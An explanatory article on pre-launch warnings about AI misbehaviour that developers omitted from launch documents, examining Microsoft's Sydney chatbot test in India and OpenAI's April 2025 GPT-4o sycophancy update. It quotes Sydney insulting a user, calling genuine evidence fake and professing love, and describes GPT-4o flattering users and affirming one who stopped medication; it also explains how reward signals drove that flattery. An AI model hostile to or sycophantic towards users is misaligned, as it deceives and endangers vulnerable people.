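# AI misbehaviour that developers were warned of before launch but left out of public documentation

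## What counts as an undisclosed internal warning

An undisclosed internal warning is a report of an AI model's misbehaviour that someone at the developer receives before launch and that the developer leaves out of the documents it publishes at launch. The developer may be the company that trained the model or one that built a product on it.

Microsoft's Sydney chatbot is one of the two cases with the fullest public record. On 23 November 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot with the same code name in its Bing search engine and did not at first reveal the Indian test (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

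In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI left these comments out of the launch note. It disclosed them a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem it wrote after withdrawing the update because it flattered users.

### How developers test a model, and what they publish

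Before a launch, a developer usually has to choose among several candidate versions of a model. The postmortem on GPT-4o describes fairly plainly how OpenAI did this in 2025.

In offline evaluations, the developer runs each candidate model through fixed sets of prompts, on mathematics, coding, chat style and so on, and scores the answers. These evaluations are easy to repeat and allow direct comparison between candidates, but they can only catch faults that somebody thought to write prompts for. When OpenAI reviewed the April 2025 update, it had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this goes against the facts or the users' own interest.

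Expert testers talk with the model at length and judge whether it behaves as it should. At OpenAI, they are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec (the company's published account of intended behaviour) very well. Staff call the exercise a "vibe check". Testers can notice things that no prompt set covers, but their impressions are hard to weigh against a score.

Red teaming is more adversarial, with people inside or outside the company trying to make the model do something harmful. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company worked on the voice version of GPT-4o with more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. They tested successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024, with ten people in the first phase and 65 in the last. OpenAI then built scored evaluations from their findings.

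In an A/B test, a small number of real users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the developer compares both groups' ratings and usage. If a model flatters people and they enjoy it, these aggregate results improve.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. In May 2025 they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress. It promised to treat such behaviour, and personality, as grounds for stopping a launch only after the GPT-4o episode. So a tester's sincere and accurate warning could have no formal standing in the launch decision.

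How much the public can read about a launch depends largely on its size. For a major launch, OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for GPT-4o covers training data and red teaming, then each risk in turn, usually with a description, the countermeasure and some results. An incremental update gets an entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The entry for 25 April 2025 is three sentences long, all about improvements. In an August 2024 entry, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses had changed, but that how to measure and communicate such changes was still a research problem.

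Even a brief document can disclose problems. In June 2025 OpenAI added a paragraph of known limitations to a short note on ChatGPT's voice feature, warning of rare unintended sounds that resembled advertisements, gibberish or background music.

Anyone who wants to show that a developer left something out has to read all of these documents, because developers have no standard place to report a known fault. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. On their scoring scheme, the largest gaps were in deception, hallucination and child safety. Such a gap is weak evidence that the developer withheld a warning, since the developer may never have run the test.

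The law does not settle what counts as undisclosed either. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide to the state's SB 53, lists what a developer must publish with a new frontier model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. None of these items covers a tester's worry about tone. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a safety and security report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A fault that a developer disclosed only to that office would still count as undisclosed here, because users could not read about it at launch.

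### Four conditions

A case has to meet four conditions:

1. The model misbehaved.
2. Someone at the developer heard about it before launch.
3. The developer did not report it in the launch documents.
4. A later source shows both the misbehaviour and the warning.

A warning has to concern something that a particular model did. A general expectation that models of some type will misbehave is not enough. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April 2025, and a researcher had described the general problem in 2021, but neither fact by itself amounts to a report about the April update.

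It also matters which version misbehaved. Microsoft told Matsakis that its Indian test had used a chat feature "based on earlier models", so a complaint from that test is evidence about the February 2023 product only to the extent that the fault carried over. Developers rarely publish enough to check whether it did. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for more uniform reporting of AI tests, includes the question of whether anyone evaluated earlier versions without reporting the results. It uses the old scientific term "file-drawer" for the risk that unwelcome findings stay unpublished.

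The second condition is that the warning reached the developer. A complaint on the developer's own support forum barely meets this condition, and one on an unrelated website meets it only if an employee saw it. When one company trains the model and another launches the product, the company that received the warning must be named. For example, Bing's chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, but a post on Microsoft's forum is not evidence that OpenAI received the warning.

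Under the third condition, a fault counts as disclosed only if the launch documents describe it specifically. A standing notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would not have told anyone that an update flattered its users. Informal remarks are harder to classify. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceding by the day after the April launch that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery. Some users will have seen this candid remark, but it was a passing comment, and it does not show whether he knew of the fault before the launch or learned of it from the first complaints.

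The fourth condition requires a later source because outsiders cannot otherwise tell a hidden warning from no warning. This source may be a postmortem, a leak, a court document, an interview, or an old public trace that nobody had noticed. Such traces can disappear. Willison (2023), a blogger who quoted the Indian forum thread in the month of the Bing launch, added in 2025 that the forum was gone and only an archived copy remained. A drawback of the condition is that it excludes any warning that never surfaces, however serious it was.

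### What "the company knew" can mean

When the Indian thread came to light in February 2023, the natural conclusion was that Microsoft had known about the misbehaviour before launch. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus asks, at first in disbelief, whether the company "knew how crazy this thing could get in November" and went ahead anyway. His evidence was the thread, which was posted on Microsoft's own website.

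A thread shows that a complaint arrived and that customer support replied only to ask whether the post concerned a Bing issue. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, said publicly that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If he was right about what he had seen, Microsoft knew of the problem only in the weakest sense, because nobody senior had read the complaint.

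A tester's vague unease is a different case. The developer has asked the tester to judge the model, and the tester has noticed something, but nobody can yet say what is wrong. It is unclear how developers should report this in a launch document. Saying that some testers disliked the model's manner would be honest but would tell users very little, though it might lead a few of them to examine the model more closely.

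A developer's knowledge of a fault is firmer once its staff have named and measured it, so that they can say what the model does and how often, or under what conditions. The developer can then no longer credibly explain its silence by saying it was unsure there was a problem. Cases can fall between unease and measurement, and the GPT-4o update probably does. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had named the fault before launch but had not yet measured it.

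Finally, the person who approved the launch may have known about the fault. Most people mean this when they say a company knew. It also bears most directly on responsibility, because that person could have stopped or delayed the launch, or had the fault written into the documents.

These mix two separate questions, how specific the warning was and who in the company received it, so they don't form a single scale. The Bing complaint was specific and quoted the chatbot's replies at length, but as far as anyone has shown, it reached only a support desk. The warning about GPT-4o was vague, at least in OpenAI's telling, but it reached the people deciding whether to launch. The company described deciding whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". "The company knew" is a defensible description of either case, but a reader who sees only that phrase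 will probably assume that a decision-maker had a precise report, which neither case is known to involve.

### Faults that fall outside the term

Many faults get through testing because nobody notices them. These are testing failures and don't count as undisclosed warnings. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Nothing in the company's note suggests that anyone had seen the problem earlier.

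Some faults come to the developer's attention only after launch, and staying silent about them is different from withholding a warning received before launch. The distinction is clear for a product that launches once, but less clear for ChatGPT, because OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries treat these emails as an early sign of trouble. They came too late to be warnings about the version those people were using. They count as warnings about the April update only if it had the same fault, which is plausible but can't be established from the emails alone.

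Developers also publish some of the faults they find in testing, as OpenAI did with the voice version of GPT-4o. In the system card of 8 August 2024, it reported "rare instances where the model would unintentionally generate an output emulating the user's voice". It included a recording in which the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's. In a footnote, it linked some of these instances to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as a cough or a fragment picked up in a noisy car.

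According to the card, OpenAI trained the model to keep to a few preset voices and added a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and cuts it off if it does not match. In internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 per cent of its alarms in English were false, and 5 per cent in other languages, so some harmless conversations would end early. OpenAI also stated that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". It called such cases rare without giving a rate, which is a real omission, but a reader of the card would have known what could happen and what the company had done about it.

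OpenAI published the card after GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024, but before the wider release of the new voice mode, the feature with the fault. The voice mode was still in a limited trial and, according to the release notes, reached Plus and Team subscribers on 24 September. This case meets the first two conditions because people at OpenAI knew before launch that the model misbehaved, but it fails the third because OpenAI disclosed the misbehaviour.

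The omission from the April 2025 note may have been deliberate, and it can look that way compared with that card, but the omission alone doesn't prove it. Whoever wrote the note may not have heard from the testers, or may have thought their complaint was a matter of taste. OpenAI explained that it had expected a "fairly subtle" update, and conceded that the release notes had not said enough about the changes. This account deserves some suspicion because OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, but it is consistent with the thin notes the company had published for earlier updates. Evidence of intent would have to link knowledge of the fault to the writing of the note, as would an early draft that mentioned the fault or a message asking a colleague to remove it.

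## A warning from an early public test: Microsoft's Bing chatbot in India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, more than two years before it launched its Bing chatbot. The company explained this only in February 2023, after the name Sydney had appeared in the press. Its spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told the Verge that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models", as Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). Parakhin, the Bing executive, gave a shorter timeline, saying Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year". Although ordinary users took part, the test still came before the launch because Microsoft had announced nothing.

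### From the complaint to the launch

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user posting as Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's support forum. Willison (2023) took the headline of *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* from the thread, including the misspelled code name. Gupta had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was superior to it, and the chatbot "became rude". When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied, "You cannot report me to anyone. No one will listen to you". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the user "either delusional or paranoid". In another reply, which Willison highlighted, it said, "I am perfect and superior".

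Besides hostility towards the user, the complaint described the chatbot's confident refusal to accept correct evidence. The chatbot gave wrong information about Elon Musk, who had just taken over Twitter, and Gupta cited Musk's own tweet about the purchase as proof. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports that the chatbot called the tweet fake, said it was made with a tool for creating fake tweets, and said no credible source had verified it.

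Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but the thread is hard to explain as a hoax. Gupta posted almost three months before the press made Sydney famous, used the code name or something close to it, and described the same behaviour that American users later encountered. Microsoft confirmed that the Indian test had taken place but did not comment on the exchange when Mollman asked about it.

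A second user in the same thread quoted the chatbot as writing "You are human, and I am bot", and said he had used it from the second week of December to the first week of January. If he was right, the fault was still there about a month before launch. His post is weaker evidence of a warning, though, because The Decoder does not date it. He must have written it in January or later, possibly after the launch.

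Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, 76 days after Gupta's post. On the same day OnMSFT, a news site about Microsoft, reported that users could join a waitlist for a "limited preview". Accounts of hostile conversations soon followed. In the best-known one, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The company had loosened the limit by 21 February, when Jordi Ribas, its head of search and AI, explained in a blog post that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model".

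Parakhin claimed "literally zero" such feedback in a tweet on Sunday 19 February. The next day Ben Schmidt, an information designer at the mapping firm Nomic, pointed to Gupta's thread in a post on the social network Mastodon, and Willison linked to the thread on his blog.

Parakhin made his claim before the thread resurfaced, so he was not trying to explain it away. He might have known about the thread and hoped that nobody would find it, but it was on a public website under his own company's name, so lying about it would have been a foolish risk. It seems more likely that he described what he had seen.

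### How a complaint can stay on a forum

A forum post can change a launch only if several people pass it along. Gupta found a place to complain, but the process visibly stalled when a support representative had to recognise the product. The representative asked whether this was a Bing issue and, to Matsakis, seemed to have no idea what was going on. That confusion is understandable if Microsoft had not told its support staff about the test. The chatbot was code-named Sydney and had no public product page, so a representative who had never heard of it could not have known which team to contact.

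Even if she had recognised it, she would still have needed a way to send the post to the people building the new Bing, and they would have had to treat it as data. Parakhin admitted that his team had missed cases in its analysis, which implies that the team analysed feedback of some kind, but he did not say whether this included the support forum. A search there for "Sydney" could have missed a thread that spelled the name "Sidney".

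Someone on the team might have read the thread and still put it aside. It was one person's account of a quarrel that the user had partly provoked, and the chatbot version might have been about to change. A single thread can also seem insignificant after a year in which, as far as Parakhin knew, nobody had complained. Misjudging a complaint that someone had read would be more serious than failing to route it, and Microsoft's public statements don't show which happened.

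The statements are also a little hard to reconcile. Microsoft said that insights from India had "helped to inform our work with the new Bing preview". If so, some feedback from the Indian test reached the launch team. Gupta's complaint either was never included in that feedback or got lost on the way. The feedback may have been mostly usage figures and ratings, in which one angry user would be hard to notice.

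Matsakis is willing to forgive executives for not reading a few forum posts, but she argues that they should have expected trouble anyway, because Microsoft had withdrawn its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after release, when it began posting racist and sexist messages. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described Tay as a catalysing event for the company. Her point is fair about how carefully Microsoft should have looked for problems, but Tay's failure is no substitute for a report about Sydney, because everyone who built chatbots in 2022 knew that they sometimes went wrong.

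Scott told Roose that such conversations were "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who headed consumer marketing at Microsoft, made a similar argument to Axios in February 2023: "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi and criticises this approach. The Indian test gives Scott and Mehdi's premise some support, since an ordinary user found the fault. But it badly weakens their defence of the launch, because Microsoft received an accurate description of the problem from that test eleven weeks before it announced the new Bing.

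### OpenAI's advice to go slower

Besides the message from Gupta, an outsider who wrote to a help desk, Microsoft received a warning in early 2023 from OpenAI, which had trained the model behind the new Bing. The Wall Street Journal reported this in June 2023, citing people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had advised against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* adds that OpenAI's reason was that an inadequately trained version could produce strange answers, but Microsoft went ahead with the integration.

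If the advice came early in the year and before the launch, it came within the first five weeks. By then, Microsoft had been working with GPT-4 for months, and the announcement was close. Following the advice so late would have been difficult, which may help explain why Microsoft didn't, although none of the reporting describes how the company reached its decision.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI had seen the model misbehave or was predicting that it would. Engineers who say a model needs more training may have watched it insult people, or may simply know from experience what undertrained models do. OpenAI had good opportunities to see the fault, because it had been testing GPT-4 with Microsoft since the late summer of 2022. But the published accounts describe a risk of bizarre answers and don't mention any particular answer that OpenAI had seen and passed on.

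The whole story warrants caution. The Journal's sources were anonymous and spoke after Bing's troubles had become notorious, when any warning they remembered was bound to seem wiser than it may have in January. OpenAI and Microsoft were partners, but their sales teams sometimes pursued the same customers. Each also seems to have thought the other moved too fast. Engadget reports that Microsoft employees were surprised by how quickly OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Microsoft told TheWrap that it "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation", and OpenAI did not immediately respond.

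The account is still plausible because it fits what happened and because Microsoft, which denied other claims about Sydney in detail, declined to deny this one. If it is accurate, the warning reached Microsoft at a much higher level than a support desk, though the reports name neither the sender nor the recipient.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the unapproved test

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board for settling this kind of disagreement before a release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a submission to the British government ahead of the AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its first use in a product. Teams from both companies documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and included the results of adversarial testing.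 Microsoft then did its own safety review of the finished product. It wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several models, "including GPT-4".

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until that April, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained a version of GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said that the board learned from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

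Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology built on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The reference to a predecessor seems inconsistent with Microsoft's own statement that the board's processes dated from 2021, but Shaw may have meant only that the companies later reorganised or renamed the board.

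His denial damaged Kokotajlo's credibility. Kokotajlo had helped organise an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to voice concerns, and reporters were looking for concrete examples. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the Indian test his "sole specific complaint" in the Times article, noted that Microsoft denied it, and told readers who wanted dramatic allegations that they would be disappointed.

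In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which brought the Indian test back into the news. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes the main passage. An employee took Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

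*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, published by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, reports that Microsoft reversed its denial after the New Yorker article appeared and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. If correct, this is the most important fact in the dispute, because Microsoft admitted what it had denied. Madhyamam attributes the denial to Shaw, but it doesn't quote a statement or name a spokesperson for the reversal. The date of the reversal is therefore less certain than that of the denial, and the wording of what Microsoft conceded is also somewhat less certain.

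Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test, but that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of the test at the time. Both can be true only if somebody below the leadership gave the advice. The outlet may instead have confused the 2022 test with the warning about the 2023 launch.

The subject came up in court a month later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit mission. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI readiness team. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She objected to the breach of procedure because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more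 powerful", though she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk.

The jury also saw parts of a video deposition by McCauley. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". TechCrunch lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023. Neither outlet reports McCauley testifying about India, so the New Yorker is the source for her connection with the episode.

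By mid-2026, three former OpenAI employees had described the bypass, one of them under oath. Together, their accounts are much stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's alone, but they aren't quite independent. All three worked at OpenAI, while Microsoft ran the test, and they may have heard about it through the same internal conversations. Microsoft's reported admission would be stronger evidence than all three accounts if a dated company statement confirmed it.

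An earlier review of the Indian test might not have helped. By Shaw's account, the board's predecessor reviewed and approved the version that Microsoft launched in February 2023, and that version argued with users and made declarations of love. The people who approved it had either not seen this behaviour or not considered it a reason to wait.

### Which model Gupta was using

It is unclear which model Gupta was using in November 2022. These episodes therefore may not show that Microsoft gave Indian users an unapproved GPT-4, received a complaint from one of them that it was abusive, and launched it anyway.

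Microsoft's statement about "earlier models" is plausible. The test began in late 2020, and Microsoft says it first explored GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, so Sydney must have run on an older model for most of the test. However, the statement covers only how the test began. Roulston did not say which model was running two years later, and a code name can easily stay the same through several changes of model. Shaw's denial in 2024 did cover the whole period, but Microsoft has reportedly withdrawn it.

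If the former employees are right that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India during 2022, it must have done so between the late summer and the end of December. Gupta's post dates from this period, but it could predate the GPT-4 test, which might have started in December. Microsoft might also have given different models to different users at the same time.

The November and February replies contain the same grandiose, repetitive insults, which also points towards GPT-4. But Microsoft steered its chatbot with what it calls a metaprompt, written instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. An older model might have sounded like GPT-4 if it had been given similar instructions.

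Parakhin's mistaken tweet is also weak evidence that something changed that autumn. If Sydney really had run for a year with hardly any complaints until November, a new model would be an obvious candidate for what may have changed. The evidence is weak because Parakhin admitted that his team had missed some of the complaints.

The chatbot seems somewhat more likely to have run on an early GPT-4 than on an older model. None of the accounts gives a starting date for the GPT-4 test or connects the test with Gupta's thread. Microsoft could settle the question from its deployment logs.

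Which model Gupta was talking to affects how seriously Microsoft should have taken the complaint at the time. If it was GPT-4, the thread described a fault in the model that the company was about to launch. If it was an older model, the launch team could reasonably have hoped that the new one would behave better. Even so, a careful team would have checked whether the fault was gone, and it did appear in the February product.

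### What Microsoft told the public

The April 2023 edition of *The new Bing*, Microsoft's paper on its responsible-AI approach to the product, describes testing in some detail. Microsoft and OpenAI began red-teaming GPT-4 without any added safeguards in the late summer of 2022. A team of experts then attacked the Bing product itself in numerous rounds before the preview. Other testers, whom Microsoft calls non-adversarial stress-testers, looked for shortcomings without trying to break anything.

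The company also built a system for measuring harm at scale. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a program used them to talk to Bing as a user would. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines that Microsoft had refined until the model's labels largely matched those of people. This system can cover far more conversations than human testers could, but it starts from harms that the experts have already imagined. Microsoft's examples of problematic content include violence, hateful speech and inaccurate information. Belittling a user after an argument about a robot doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

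Microsoft does not mention the Indian test in its account of how it identified harms. It discusses hostile replies in a short passage on "conversational drift", writing that it learned "during the preview period" that very long sessions could produce answers that were "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". That is a very mild description of what Gupta and Roose had encountered, and it places the discovery after the launch.

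Microsoft may be technically right about the date. Conversational drift concerns the length of a chat, and Gupta complained about rudeness without identifying length as the cause. The company may have learned about the connection with long sessions only from the preview, when many more people were using the chatbot. But a reader of the paper would conclude that nobody had encountered the unpleasant tone before February, when by April Microsoft had known about an earlier case for about two months.

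Microsoft was more open in the paper about false information. It warned that Bing could state things its sources did not contain, reported that early evaluations had found this more often with calculations, financial data and precise dates, and advised users to check Bing's answers. This at least partly covers Gupta's complaint about Musk, although the warning does not mention that Bing might call a user's correct evidence a hoax.

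The April edition includes lessons from the preview, so it can't be exactly what users could read on launch day. It is still a useful guide to what was left out at launch, because Microsoft would have had little reason to describe the Indian complaints in February and delete them by April, after they had become news. Matsakis independently reported that the company did not at first reveal the Indian test or what it might have learned there. Around the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, assured the public that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together. In October 2023, when Microsoft presented Bing Chat to the British government as an example of careful risk management, it again began its account with red teaming and did not mention India.

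### How much Microsoft knew

Gupta's complaint meets the four conditions for an undisclosed internal warning, one of them narrowly. A chatbot misbehaved, the later thread and Microsoft's own confirmation of the test support the account, and the company almost certainly left the behaviour out of what it published at launch. The narrow condition is that Microsoft received the warning. A support representative answered the post, but there is no evidence that anyone who worked on the launch saw it, so Microsoft knew of the behaviour only in the weakest sense. The Decoder claimed more in its headline, that Microsoft "knew the Bing bot was a little weird" and launched it anyway.

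OpenAI's advice did reach Microsoft as a company, and it concerned this model. But as reported it was a forecast, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the warning concern something the model did. If OpenAI turns out to have sent examples of bizarre answers with the advice, it would count as a warning from the people best placed to give one, and Microsoft would have launched despite it.

The missing approval for the Indian test shows that Microsoft skipped a safety procedure, which is serious but isn't evidence of how the model behaved. Campbell could consistently object to the bypass and regard the model as fairly harmless. But Kokotajlo remarked that the Deployment Safety Board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely, which could make the bypass evidence of knowledge. He did not date these reports. If they reached the board before 7 February 2023, the body responsible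 for approving releases had heard about the misbehaviour and let the launch proceed, and "the company knew" would be true in its strongest sense for both Microsoft and OpenAI. They may equally have been the reports circulating widely a week after the launch, since the new Bing was then still in a limited preview ahead of a wider rollout.

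## Expert testers outweighed by user metrics: the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that it had weighed its testers' objection to the GPT-4o update and launched anyway, whereas nobody has shown that a complaint about Sydney reached the people who launched it. People still dispute how clear the testers' objection was and whether a careful company would have acted on it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday, when Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT's absurd praise. Four former US government technologists collected some of the worst in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". It reportedly told a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the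 walls, "I'm proud of you".

On Sunday 27 April, Altman conceded that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, to reduce the flattery quickly. It began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday. All users were back on that version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI published a short explanation the same day and the full postmortem on Friday 2 May.

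### How the model became sycophantic

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

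OpenAI's April update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

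Some invented scores show how changes that are harmless individually can together make a model flatter users. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal carries 90 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If one change cuts that weight to 75 per cent, the honest answer still leads by 0.725 to 0.675. But if two such changes cut it to 60 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68, and training then favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights it gives these signals.

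Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the new signal was also easy to exploit. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the one they prefer. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so OpenAI would have needed a less common kind of reward model, and reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as happens with every thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

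Two OpenAI employees gave their own explanations, according to Georgetown Law. Joanne Jang, head of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Both may be right, since the new system prompt helped on Sunday night but OpenAI still had to bring back the old model, which suggests the training was also at fault.

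### What each review showed

The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, but they did not include one for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and that OpenAI was already working on its own. OpenAI used offline scores as a proxy for how useful a model would be and did not say they could block a launch.

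Expert testing was the only stage where anyone noticed a problem. Testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI considered their opinion when deciding whether to launch, but the testers could not block the update.

The safety evaluations did have that power, but they dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes questions. They were poorly suited to catching a model that encourages a user's delusion, because the user intends no harm and may not ask a question at all. The update evidently passed, but OpenAI did not publish separate results for it because the company writes system cards only for big launches.

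In the A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version, which staff came to call HH, seemed to like it. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI cited the positive result as its reason for launching HH.

But the A/B test was unusually weak evidence for this update, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge it. If the training worked at all, ratings would rise whether the answers had become better or merely more flattering.

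Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert was more sympathetic. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release and that nearly all of them looked strong. He wrote that slightly strange models are common in development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, so researchers who have spent their careers improving measurable scores are reluctant to trust a gut feeling over them.

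### Two accounts of the objection

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its internal hands-on testing. By this account, the testers sensed a change, which they described as one of tone, but did not identify the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw the update a few days later.

The November 2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries makes the warning sound more definite. The Model Behavior team ran the vibe check on HH and said it felt off. The model was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team then set up its Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes" when the time came to decide.

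OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the launch, when memories were fresh, and it could consult everyone involved and every message they had sent. It also had a motive to describe the warning as vague, because ignoring a clear warning would look worse. Still, it volunteered that testers had objected. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers.

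The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, but far fewer support the claims that matter here. One member of Model Behavior told the reporters that the team had thought HH was off, and three employees described the Slack channel. They spoke after the update had become notorious and families had begun to sue. Because the team had been proved right, its members could easily remember their objection as stronger than it was, without being dishonest.

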